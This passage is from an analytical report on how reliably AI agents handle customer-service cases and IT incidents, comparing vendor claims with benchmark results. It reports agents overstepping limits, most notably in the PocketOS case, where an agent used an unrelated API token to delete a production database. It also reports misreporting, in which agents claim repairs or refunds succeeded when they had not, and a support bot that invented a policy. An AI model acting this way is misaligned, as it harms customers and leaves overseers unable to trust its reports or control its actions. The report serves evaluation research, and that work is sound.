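It also doesn't specify how serious the incidents were. The 1.5 million incidents across 3,000 services average about 500 per service. If the August count began in about July 2025, as the April one did, that is more than one a day for each service. Most were probably minor alerts, not outages that customers would notice. An agent could reach 50% by resolving only minor faults.

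Repeat faults can raise Microsoft's resolution rate further. If the agent restarts the leaking checkout service every night, it can add 30 resolved incidents in a month. If an engineer fixes the code on the first day, the alerts stop and there are no more incidents to resolve. Nightly restarts would therefore produce a higher rate than fixing the code, unless Microsoft leaves out incidents that come back.

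AbdulAziz reports that the team for Azure App Service, which runs websites for Microsoft's customers, reduced the time needed to mitigate an incident to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when people worked alone. That is about 800 times faster, but the incidents may not be comparable. If the agent handles familiar faults that are quick to fix and leaves the difficult ones to people, its time will be much shorter even if an engineer could have fixed the same faults just as fast. A few incidents that stayed open for weeks could also account for much of the 40.5-hour average. A fair test would randomly assign similar incidents to the agent or to engineers, but Microsoft doesn't report one.

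### What AWS's accuracy figures count

AWS's best-known figures measure diagnosis, so they can't be compared with Microsoft's 50%. In the December 2025 talk, the product manager said the agent had handled more than 1,000 real incidents at Amazon and found the root cause in 86% of them. AWS staff checked the results by hand with the teams that had been on call, which makes this figure more informative than most because those teams knew the incidents. The diagnosis was still wrong or incomplete in roughly 14% of incidents, and AWS didn't say whether those were the more serious ones.

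In March 2026 AWS reported 94% root cause accuracy, based on results from customers and partners who had tried the preview. They had different systems and may have used different standards for a correct diagnosis, so the eight-point rise from the earlier figure doesn't show that the agent improved. The 94% may also be a maximum, because it appears in a list that begins with "up to" a 75% reduction in repair time. Microsoft's nearest equivalent measures opinion rather than accuracy, with 89% of responses from its Container Apps engineers to the agent's diagnoses being positive.

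AWS's customers provide a few comparisons of how long faults take with and without the agent. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave the agent a network fault that its own team had taken more than five hours to diagnose, and the agent found the cause in 15 minutes. Comparing times on the same fault is better than comparing averages, but this was a single case that the bank chose after solving it. At Western Governors University, an American online university, engineers using the agent resolved a disruption in 28 minutes. AWS compares this with two hours, which is an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

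AWS has also published two accounts of what seems to be the same investigation at Zenchef, a restaurant software company. In both, the problem appeared during a company hackathon, the agent ruled out authentication and then looked at recent deployments, and the work took 20 to 30 minutes. The March account traces the problem to wrong access settings on a server, and the later one to a new software version that couldn't handle an unexpected value in a database. If they describe the same investigation, at least one gives the wrong cause, yet both report a 75% saving in time.

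## Wrong answers, broken rules and inconsistent results in customer cases

An agent can fail a customer in five main ways. The refund for the broken headphones can illustrate each of them. The headphones arrived twelve days ago, and the refund rule allows 30 days.

| Failure | What the agent does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or policy | Says the shop never refunds headphones, though no such rule exists | Comparing the reply with the written rules |
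| Misapplied rule | Refuses because it uses an old 10-day limit | Checking which rule was in force |
| Wrong change to a record | Refunds $600, or refunds someone else's order | Comparing the records before and after |
| Disclosure before an identity check | Reads out the delivery address to someone who has given only a name | Checking the order of events in the transcript |
| False claim of success | Says the refund is on its way after the payment system returned an error | Comparing the reply with the payment record |

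Any of these failures can come with a polite, fluent reply, so a company that reads only the agent's messages will miss many of them.

### An invented policy at Cursor

In April 2025, users of the programming assistant Cursor found that switching between devices logged them out. Some emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. The email, which eWeek quotes, described "one device per subscription" as a security feature. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was a bot and that the policy didn't exist. Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Some users had already said they were cancelling.

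The bot caused damage without changing any accounts, so tighter limits on its tools wouldn't have helped. It made an ordinary bug look like a deliberate restriction, which gave customers a reason to leave instead of waiting for a fix. Air Canada's chatbot similarly misinformed a customer about refunds, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

### Misapplied rules, wrong records and false reports

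Agents also make mistakes with rules that do exist. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 test tasks built from the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has to find the relevant rules in 789 documents, some of them out of date. Choosing the newest document doesn't always work. For example, an expired insurance policy may still cover an accident that happened while it was in force.

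Some rules apply at every step, not only at the end. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill breaks the rule, even if a later refund brings the balance back above $20. Checking only the closing balance would miss the violation, so Zhao and colleagues check the whole history of each run. One small model, Qwen3.8-27B, achieved the customer's goal in 42.0% of runs but broke a rule in more than a fifth of those, so only 32.7% of all runs achieved the goal without a violation.

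A wrong change to a record can be just as hard to spot. In an example from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), an agent put the same $15.50 purchase through twice. It gave an acceptable reply and used the required tools in the right order. The only sign of the mistake was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155. When Rabanser and colleagues looked for rule violations in τ-bench conversations, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model.

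If an AI agent discloses personal information before checking a customer's identity, the customer's record won't show it, because reading an address, for example, doesn't change the record. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the full transcripts for missing identity checks and other violations. Serious violations, such as exposing private data, were rare, but a company with a million conversations a year could still have many.

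False claims of success often begin with a tool error. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of 14 models on a test called Thinkingbox. On average, in 80% of the failures the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition, and some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a wrong change that the software accepted.

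Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce found that grading only the replies overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems they examined. Resolution rates have the same weakness when the seller's language model judges only the conversation.

A low rate of forbidden actions can make a useless agent look safe, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. In the 165 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%.

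Complaints require judgement as well as correct actions. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complaints in which the customer revealed the details gradually. The agents often offered compensation before finding out what had gone wrong. Such an offer may satisfy the customer and count as a resolution, but the company may pay too much and leave the underlying fault in place. A written procedure raised GPT-5's average score for handling complaints from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5.

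### How τ-bench grades an agent

In Yao and colleagues' test shop, a language model plays each customer by following private instructions. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the only correct outcome is for the agent to return the bottle, which saves $54.04, and leave the other items alone. When the conversation ends, the grading software compares the shop's database with a copy in which this return is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for the two savings amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

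This makes grading fast and repeatable, because the correct database is the same however the customer phrases her request. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times while writing the test, to find instructions that allowed more than one outcome. But the grading checks so little of the conversation that an agent could invent a policy or read out an address too early and still pass.

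In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and about 35% of a second set, in which the agent works for an airline. The airline score was probably too low because some of the expected answers were wrong. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly for the models they tested. The newest version of the test from Yao and colleagues' company, Sierra, includes corrections to the older tasks.

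Today's models score near the maximum on one of the successors, the telecom part of τ²-Bench. In this test, the customer can also act on the system, as a real customer does when restarting a phone. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

Another successor, the banking test in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is still difficult. The agent has to find the bank's rules among about 700 linked documents, and the best models passed about 25.5% of attempts when the test launched in March. Search was only part of the problem, since the best models reached only about 40% even when their instructions already contained the essential documents (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). Scores have since doubled. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* ranking with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

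A high score on one test is weak evidence that an agent will do well on another. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never fails on the telecom test, passed 32% of attempts on Thinkingbox and only 8% of those involving car insurance.

### Average success and repeated success

These scores are all averages, so they don't show whether an agent would handle the same case correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate.

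To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, and the tester wants pass^2. Four attempts make six pairs, and both attempts succeeded in three of them, so the estimate is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, which is too high on average because it also pairs each attempt with itself. The tester then averages the estimates for all tasks.

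The measure matters because two agents with the same 90% average success rate can fail in different ways. An erratic agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while a steady one might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |
| Chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure | 90% | 0% |

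Both agents fail the same number of customers. If eight customers arrive with randomly chosen tasks, each agent has a 43% chance of serving all eight correctly. The agents differ in whether the company can tell in advance which customers they will fail.

If an agent is consistent, testing can show which requests it always gets wrong. If it always fails on refunds to gift cards, for example, the company can send those requests to employees and let the agent handle the rest alone. This works only if the software recognises a gift card refund before the agent acts on it. If the company skips the testing, the agent will fail every customer who asks for a gift card refund.

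The erratic agent's failures aren't confined to one type of request, so the company can't avoid them by withholding that type from the agent. It has to check the result of each case, have a person approve each action, or limit the cost of a mistake, for example with a low refund cap. If software can detect a failure, a second attempt brings total success to 99%, but a retry is safe only if the failed attempt changed nothing.

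### Results over repeated attempts

Thinkingbox, a test that Li and colleagues developed largely at Microsoft, has each model attempt every task 20 times, which is more than most tests do. Its 507 tasks cover five fields: retail, travel bookings, car insurance, a digital bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and staff support. The test resets its records before each attempt. Grading software accepts any route to the right result but rejects missing, wrong or extra changes. For 30 tasks, it also checks the agent's final message.

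CRM-Agent-Bench covers 555 tasks in nine business areas. It can check the final records, as well as whether the agent took the required actions in the required order and avoided forbidden ones. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check that applies.

| Test | Model | Average success | Attempts per task | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% |
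| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% |
| Thinkingbox | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% |
| BizAgentBench | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 3 | 40.0% |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 3 | 78.2% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average on Thinkingbox, 66.5%, and was more consistent than that average suggests. It passed about 241 tasks in all 20 trials and averaged about 36% on the other 266. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never pass one 20 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a company would have learned very little from a single trial of most tasks.

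Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough for a company with thousands of cases. An agent with a 97% chance of success on a task would pass all 20 attempts more than half the time. It would then mishandle about 300 of the next 10,000 such requests.

Results also vary by type of work. Claude Opus 5 averaged 81% on Thinkingbox's retail tasks but 50% on travel bookings. In CRM-Agent-Bench's main comparison, which ran each task once, the 16 systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6% overall. Customer support was the hardest area by far, with an average of 56.4%. The best system for customer support, Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 68.0% there but ranked twelfth overall, so a company that chose its support agent by the overall ranking would have missed it.

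Agents' reliability has risen more slowly than their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of general research tasks. They used twelve measures, in four groups, to assess whether an agent repeats its results, copes with changed conditions, recognises when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

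Their measure of consistency doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent would score 0.64 and the steady agent 1. Consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

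Rephrased instructions caused agents more trouble than technical faults. Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made some tool calls fail or changed the data format. But many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, and the newest models had improved only modestly. This is a problem for customer service because customers rarely describe the same fault in the same way.

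An agent with a very high average success rate must also be consistent. The best agent on the telecom test averaged 99.3%, so its pass^8, the rate of success on all eight attempts at a task, must be at least 94%. The gap between average and repeated success is therefore widest on harder work, such as the Thinkingbox tasks.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The main objection to these tests is that a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

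The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. People were also more likely to object when something went wrong.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the same agent's success rate on the same shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer. They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. At each level of difficulty, the agent's success rate with Americans differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

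Part of that difference probably arises because they sorted the tasks by difficulty using five simulated runs. The agent may have failed a task all five times partly by chance, so it would tend to do better on that task with any new customer. The gap is much smaller across all difficulty levels, where the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans and 50% in the simulated runs.

Differences between groups of customers are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. A test with one simulated customer would miss this gap. The agent in the study was GPT-4o, so the gap may be different for newer models.

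Studies with people also have problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone in 62% of the conversations with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. But the people were acting out written instructions, and real customers are less likely to forget what they wanted help with.

People can also disagree with the grading software. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered 71% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures successful. They may have been right in some cases, since an agent that correctly refuses a request has done its job. In others, they may have been happy with a result that broke the shop's rules. A customer's satisfaction is therefore not enough to show that the agent acted correctly.

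One response is to make simulated customers more difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes uncooperative customers for τ-bench, with a check that they still give the agent all the information it needs. Without that check, an agent could fail the test because the customer never provided an order number. But it is hard to make simulated customers more realistic through instructions alone. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

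Zhou and colleagues still defend simulation for broad comparisons between agents. They recommend that people then play the customer in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field, to check whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Repeated testing would be hard without simulation, since 20 attempts at each Thinkingbox task require 10,140 conversations per model.

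## Wrong diagnoses and incomplete repairs in IT systems

A cleared alert doesn't prove that a repair worked. Restarting the shop's leaking checkout servers only delays the next alert, and after other bad repairs, the original alert never returns. If orders are piling up in a queue, an agent that empties it clears the alert but loses the orders. Giving the checkout service more database connections may get orders moving but leave too few connections for the login service. If the agent changes a setting only in a running program, the change disappears when that program next restarts, perhaps weeks later.

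A test that counts a cleared alert as success will miss all of this. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *SREGym* that an agent could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older test, by repeatedly restarting programs, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

### Twenty faults in live applications

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard with 20 repair tasks for three live applications: shop software, a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. Simulated users keep sending requests while the agent works. In one task, the database rejects every change and, separately, the queue of background jobs fills up. The agent has an hour and limited access.

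To pass, the agent must restore the service safely. After the agent finishes, software checks for three minutes whether the application answers requests quickly and without errors. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. Finally, it checks that the agent left protected data intact and changed only permitted settings. Fu and colleagues confirmed for every task that their own fix passes and that doing nothing fails.

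The researchers ran 3,000 trials with ten models, each at several settings that control how much reasoning the model does. GPT-6 Astra, at its best setting, had the highest pass rate, 64.3%. The table averages each model's results over all its settings.

| Model | Trials passed | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | Ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | Stopped before the service recovered |
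| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | Stopped before the service recovered |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | Ran out of time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | Repair didn't last |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | Changed something off limits |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | Repair didn't last |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | Changed something off limits |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | Repair didn't last |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | Ran out of time |

The test had only 20 tasks, 13 of them in the chat service, so the margins of error are wide. GPT-6 Astra's average could be anywhere from 43% to 74%, and its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. Its estimated rate of passing the same task three times in a row was 41%. Among the eight models with five deliberation settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, which could also be due to chance, while the cost per trial more than doubled.

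Across all ten models, the failures divide as follows.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 26.5% |
| The agent reported success while the service was still unhealthy | 23.9% |
| The agent changed a setting that was off limits | 21.9% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 16.3% |
| The agent left a planted fault or its damage in place | 8.7% |
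| Other | 2.6% |

The shares are approximate because they cover 1,948 failures, while the pass rates imply only about 1,860. Fu and colleagues also counted each failure once, under the first description that fitted, which makes leftover faults and damage look rarer than they were. In total, the agent left faults or damage behind in 809 of the failures, or 42%.

### Stopping too early and changing too much

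Agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials but still failed 41% of them. About half of these failures happened only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining when the agent reported success. More often, the fault had left backlogs or duplicate records that the agent never cleared. In most of the other failures, the agent failed a safety check, for example by setting a connection limit correctly and then raising it too far.

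Stopping too early was a common mistake, yet agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or longer passed 19%. One explanation is that the slower agents kept changing things. Agents that made further changes after the full fix passed 53% of the time, against 70% for those that made none. An agent may also keep working because it can see that something is still wrong, so the delay may not have caused the failures. Differences in task difficulty don't explain the pattern, since quick finishers also did better within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough trials to compare. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the service under load and leave a correct fix alone.

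Partial repairs almost never passed. Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault, and in 595 trials of these tasks the agent carried out only part of the solution. It reported the work as complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Even an agent that tests its work can wrongly conclude that a repair succeeded if the test is too short. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden program restore a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after testing the database with a single write, which happened to succeed before the fault came back.

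### How a diagnosis goes wrong

SREGym tests diagnosis and repair separately on 90 problems in live systems. The best agent at diagnosis, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the cause in 72.6% of attempts. Clark and colleagues then added brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Claude Code's rate fell to 62.6%, and every other agent's fell too.

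The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was already investigating. Faults below the application level were especially hard to diagnose. When Clark and colleagues made a server's disk return occasional read errors, the agents whose runs they examined blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk.

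Sometimes the agent can't see the evidence it needs. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that worked on database faults in a live system. Five of the incidents were caused by the timing of simultaneous operations, and in all five the agent lacked access to some of the necessary data. It reached the answer by trial and error, and each wrong guess required a new software release. ARGUS had the same problem with Amazon's registry, and a better model would have lacked the data too.

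### Right diagnosis, wrong repair

An agent that identifies a fault correctly may still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with R2Act, a benchmark of 302 faults planted in a demonstration online shop. Models received the logs, metrics and system records and were asked for a diagnosis and a repair. With retrieved examples to consult, five models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases. But even when they got both the service and the type of fault right, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid. Without the examples, 59.1% to 75.3% of such repairs were invalid.

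When a program had crashed or a processor was overloaded, the models proposed a valid repair at least 92% of the time. The usual remedy for these routine faults, restarting the program or running more copies of it, was correct. The models never proposed a valid repair for faults in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address. Restarting a service doesn't help if other programs still can't find it. The agent has to repair the name lookup and specify which connection it is repairing, and the models often left the connection out.

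Once a fault is correctly diagnosed, a simple table that assigns one standard repair to each type of fault does about as well as the best model. The table, which was given the correct diagnosis every time, produced a valid repair in 59.9% of cases, compared with 60.5% of the cases the best model diagnosed correctly.

R2Act probably overstates how many faults would stay unrepaired in practice. About 30% of the invalid repairs named a plausible action but gave an incomplete or badly formed plan. A real system might return an error that lets the agent correct the plan. Qi and colleagues also ran one model's repairs on a live system and found that all 146 valid ones worked. But they counted a recovery only if the repair was already on their list of valid ones, so the test can't show whether some of the "invalid" repairs would also have worked.

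Agents in SREGym could try again, and they did better. After a correct diagnosis, they repaired the fault 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and the noise. After a wrong one, they still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, either because a common remedy happened to suit the symptom or because they saw the failure persist and tried something else. In a live shop, unlike in a test system, every failed attempt can affect customers.

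*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human database administrators on 106 scenarios in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. A repair counted as safe only if it solved the problem without breaking a safety constraint. The administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best of eight automated systems did so in 17.9%.

| Result across 848 automated runs | Share of runs |
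|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Problem solved | 19.6% |
| Problem solved safely | 12.4% |

More than a third of the repairs that worked were unsafe. The gap between people and agents may have narrowed, because two of the eight systems ran on GPT-5.5, which is older than any of the OpenAI models in Incident-Arena. But the human result shows that the scenarios were solvable, which a low score for agents alone can't show.

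### Sixty overlapping faults

These tests mostly give the agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an agent in charge of a live application for a nominal 90 minutes and introduces about sixty faults during the first hour. On average about six are active at once, with a peak of 11. Nobody tells the agent that a fault has begun. The test starts the agent every two minutes and gives it up to 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. The test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it works before then.

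The agent can earn a third of a point for each of three steps: grouping a fault's alerts into an incident, locating the cause, and repairing it. A later step counts only if the agent also completed the earlier ones. Suppose that of 60 faults, the agent groups 40 correctly, locates 24 of those and repairs 3 of those. Its score out of 100 is

100 × (40 + 24 + 3) / (3 × 60) = 37.2

An agent can score 37.2 while repairing only 5% of the faults. If it attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, the test halves that score to 18.6.

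Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3, but very little of it came from repairs. It used ordinary rules to group most alerts and called the model Kimi K2.5 once per round to diagnose faults and plan repairs. It grouped 77.5% of faults, located 49.1% and repaired 1.7%. A fixed script with no AI had the highest repair rate, 2.4%, and came second overall with a score of 33.5.

Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and say neither is the most capable available. They chose cheaper models because engineers have to process so many alerts. Stronger models might score higher, so the results are better evidence about the effect of a heavy workload than about the limits of current AI.

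A heavier workload appears to greatly reduce the share of faults an agent repairs. One agent running Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of faults in runs with five, 18.3% in runs with ten and 0.6% in runs with about sixty. The number of faults explains only part of the drop, because the shorter runs also left every fault active until the end, which gave the agent more time. As the workload grew, this agent wrote far more incident reports but took few additional actions.

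An agent could diagnose a fault correctly and still fail just because it took too long to fix it. In two runs, the fault was a version of a service released with a faulty label, and the remedy was to roll it back. Keep-agent did so about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. Claude Code also identified the right service, but it tried two settings changes and a patch first. When it ordered the rollback, the fault had only two minutes left, and the repair came too late.

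Some agents made matters worse. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests with a run in which nobody intervened. One agent using Kimi K2.5 had about 50% more, while the same design using GPT-5.6 Luna had 6.5% fewer. Each application had only one main run, so these differences are uncertain.

Repair rates were far higher in SREGym than in SRE-Marathon. Stratus, an agent built for IT operations, repaired 78.5% of SREGym's problems when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences between the models tested explain only some of the gap, because Kimi K2.5 was tested on both and its repair rate was about 40% in SREGym and no more than 2.3% in SRE-Marathon.

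Time limits probably explain much of the rest. SREGym allows 30 minutes per problem, and Stratus took almost 13 minutes on average with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more than 22 with Kimi K2.5. Both averages are longer than any fault stays active in SRE-Marathon's main runs. Noise also cut the repair rate of the stronger version of Stratus from 78.5% to 61.1%, although Claude Code's rate hardly changed. Overlapping faults add difficulty because one alert may fit several of them. In SRE-Marathon, 39% to 76% of alerts fit more than one fault, depending on the application.

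SREGym also includes many problems taken from older tests. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 63.7% of attempts at these. On new types of failure, including faulty hardware and several faults at once, it did so in 17.9% of attempts, even without noise.

### Benchmark scores and production claims

Companies report better results than most of these tests show. Microsoft reports that "up to 50%" of incidents are resolved without a person, and AWS reports 94% accuracy in diagnosis. The company and test figures can both be correct, because test designers select difficult faults, while a live system repeatedly produces the same easy ones.

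R2Act shows how much a model's score depends on the mix of incidents. Its best model proposed a valid repair for 60.3% of incidents. It was right every time about crashed programs, overloaded processors and slow network connections, which made up 28% of the test, and wrong every time about DNS faults, which made up 32%. If 90% of a company's incidents were of the first three types and 10% were DNS faults, the same model would score 90%. SRE-Marathon's schedule is also deliberately harsher than a typical hour in production.

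Production figures, by contrast, can overstate how well agents perform. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) points out that published results for IT agents rarely include a comparison with the agent switched off, so readers can't tell whether the agent helped or the incident was easy. A company may also count a fault as resolved when its alert clears. By that standard, many of the Incident-Arena trials that failed because the repair didn't last would have counted as successes.

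Production agents may have one advantage, a record of the company's past incidents. In R2Act, retrieved examples raised the best model's share of valid repairs from 31.5% to 60.3%. Odmark and colleagues found much less benefit when they gave their own agent reports of earlier incidents. Its score rose by an average of 3.9 points out of 100, which could have been chance, and their first, smaller samples had overstated the effects about threefold. The benefit depended more on whether the earlier faults had worked in the same way as the new one than on how many reports the agent could search. A long incident history should therefore help most with faults that recur, and much less with kinds of fault that are new to the company.

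## Actions that nobody authorised

An agent can do something that nobody at the company wanted, even when every system it used accepted the request. Software usually checks that a request comes with a valid password or key, but it has no way to check whether anyone asked for the action. Unauthorised actions happen mainly when the agent infers a permission that nobody gave it, or when it obeys text that an outsider has planted in something it reads, such as an email or an error log.

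### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is not an IT operations product, but here it could reach live infrastructure, as many operations agents can.

The main account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted about 30 hours after the deletion. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its login details did not match the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or block of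 storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database (the one customers were using) and its backups.

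The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no records of some of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway published its own account, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with one request. His account differs from Crane's on other points.

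| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a less powerful token? | No, every token has full access | Yes, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious |
| Were there other backups? | The newest one he could recover was three months old | Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters |
| Did PocketOS lose its data? | Three months of reservations were gone | Railway later recovered all of it |

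The last answer matters most, and the accounts differ on it mainly because Crane wrote before the recovery. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS got its data back, so Techzine's earlier report that the company could not fully recover it is out of date. Abdelwahab concedes much of Crane's complaint about the token, acknowledging that the easiest way through Railway's setup produced one with more access than the work required. Both men had reasons to stress the other side's failings, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure.

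Railway already had a safeguard that could have prevented the immediate loss. A person who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used the API, the interface for programs, where deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. Other companies may have the same gap if they built warnings and undo buttons only into the screens that people use.

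In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software, also deleted data from a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both incidents as examples of agents crossing boundaries on production systems, along with cases involving Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 cases with elements of both overreach and deception. But a catalogue of known cases can't show how often agents overreach, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

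### What agents do with vague instructions

Ji and colleagues measured overreach under controlled conditions. They wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of software tools. Each is a routine operations job, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of changes to a program's code), rolling back a release or silencing an alert. None of the requests is malicious, but most leave something out.

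The researchers varied the wording of each request across four levels of clarity about the action the user wanted, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of potential damage. This produced 32 versions of each task and 2,208 requests in all. One version might name the exact branch to delete, while another might call it "the old one" when several branches fit. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so differences between versions could be attributed to the wording.

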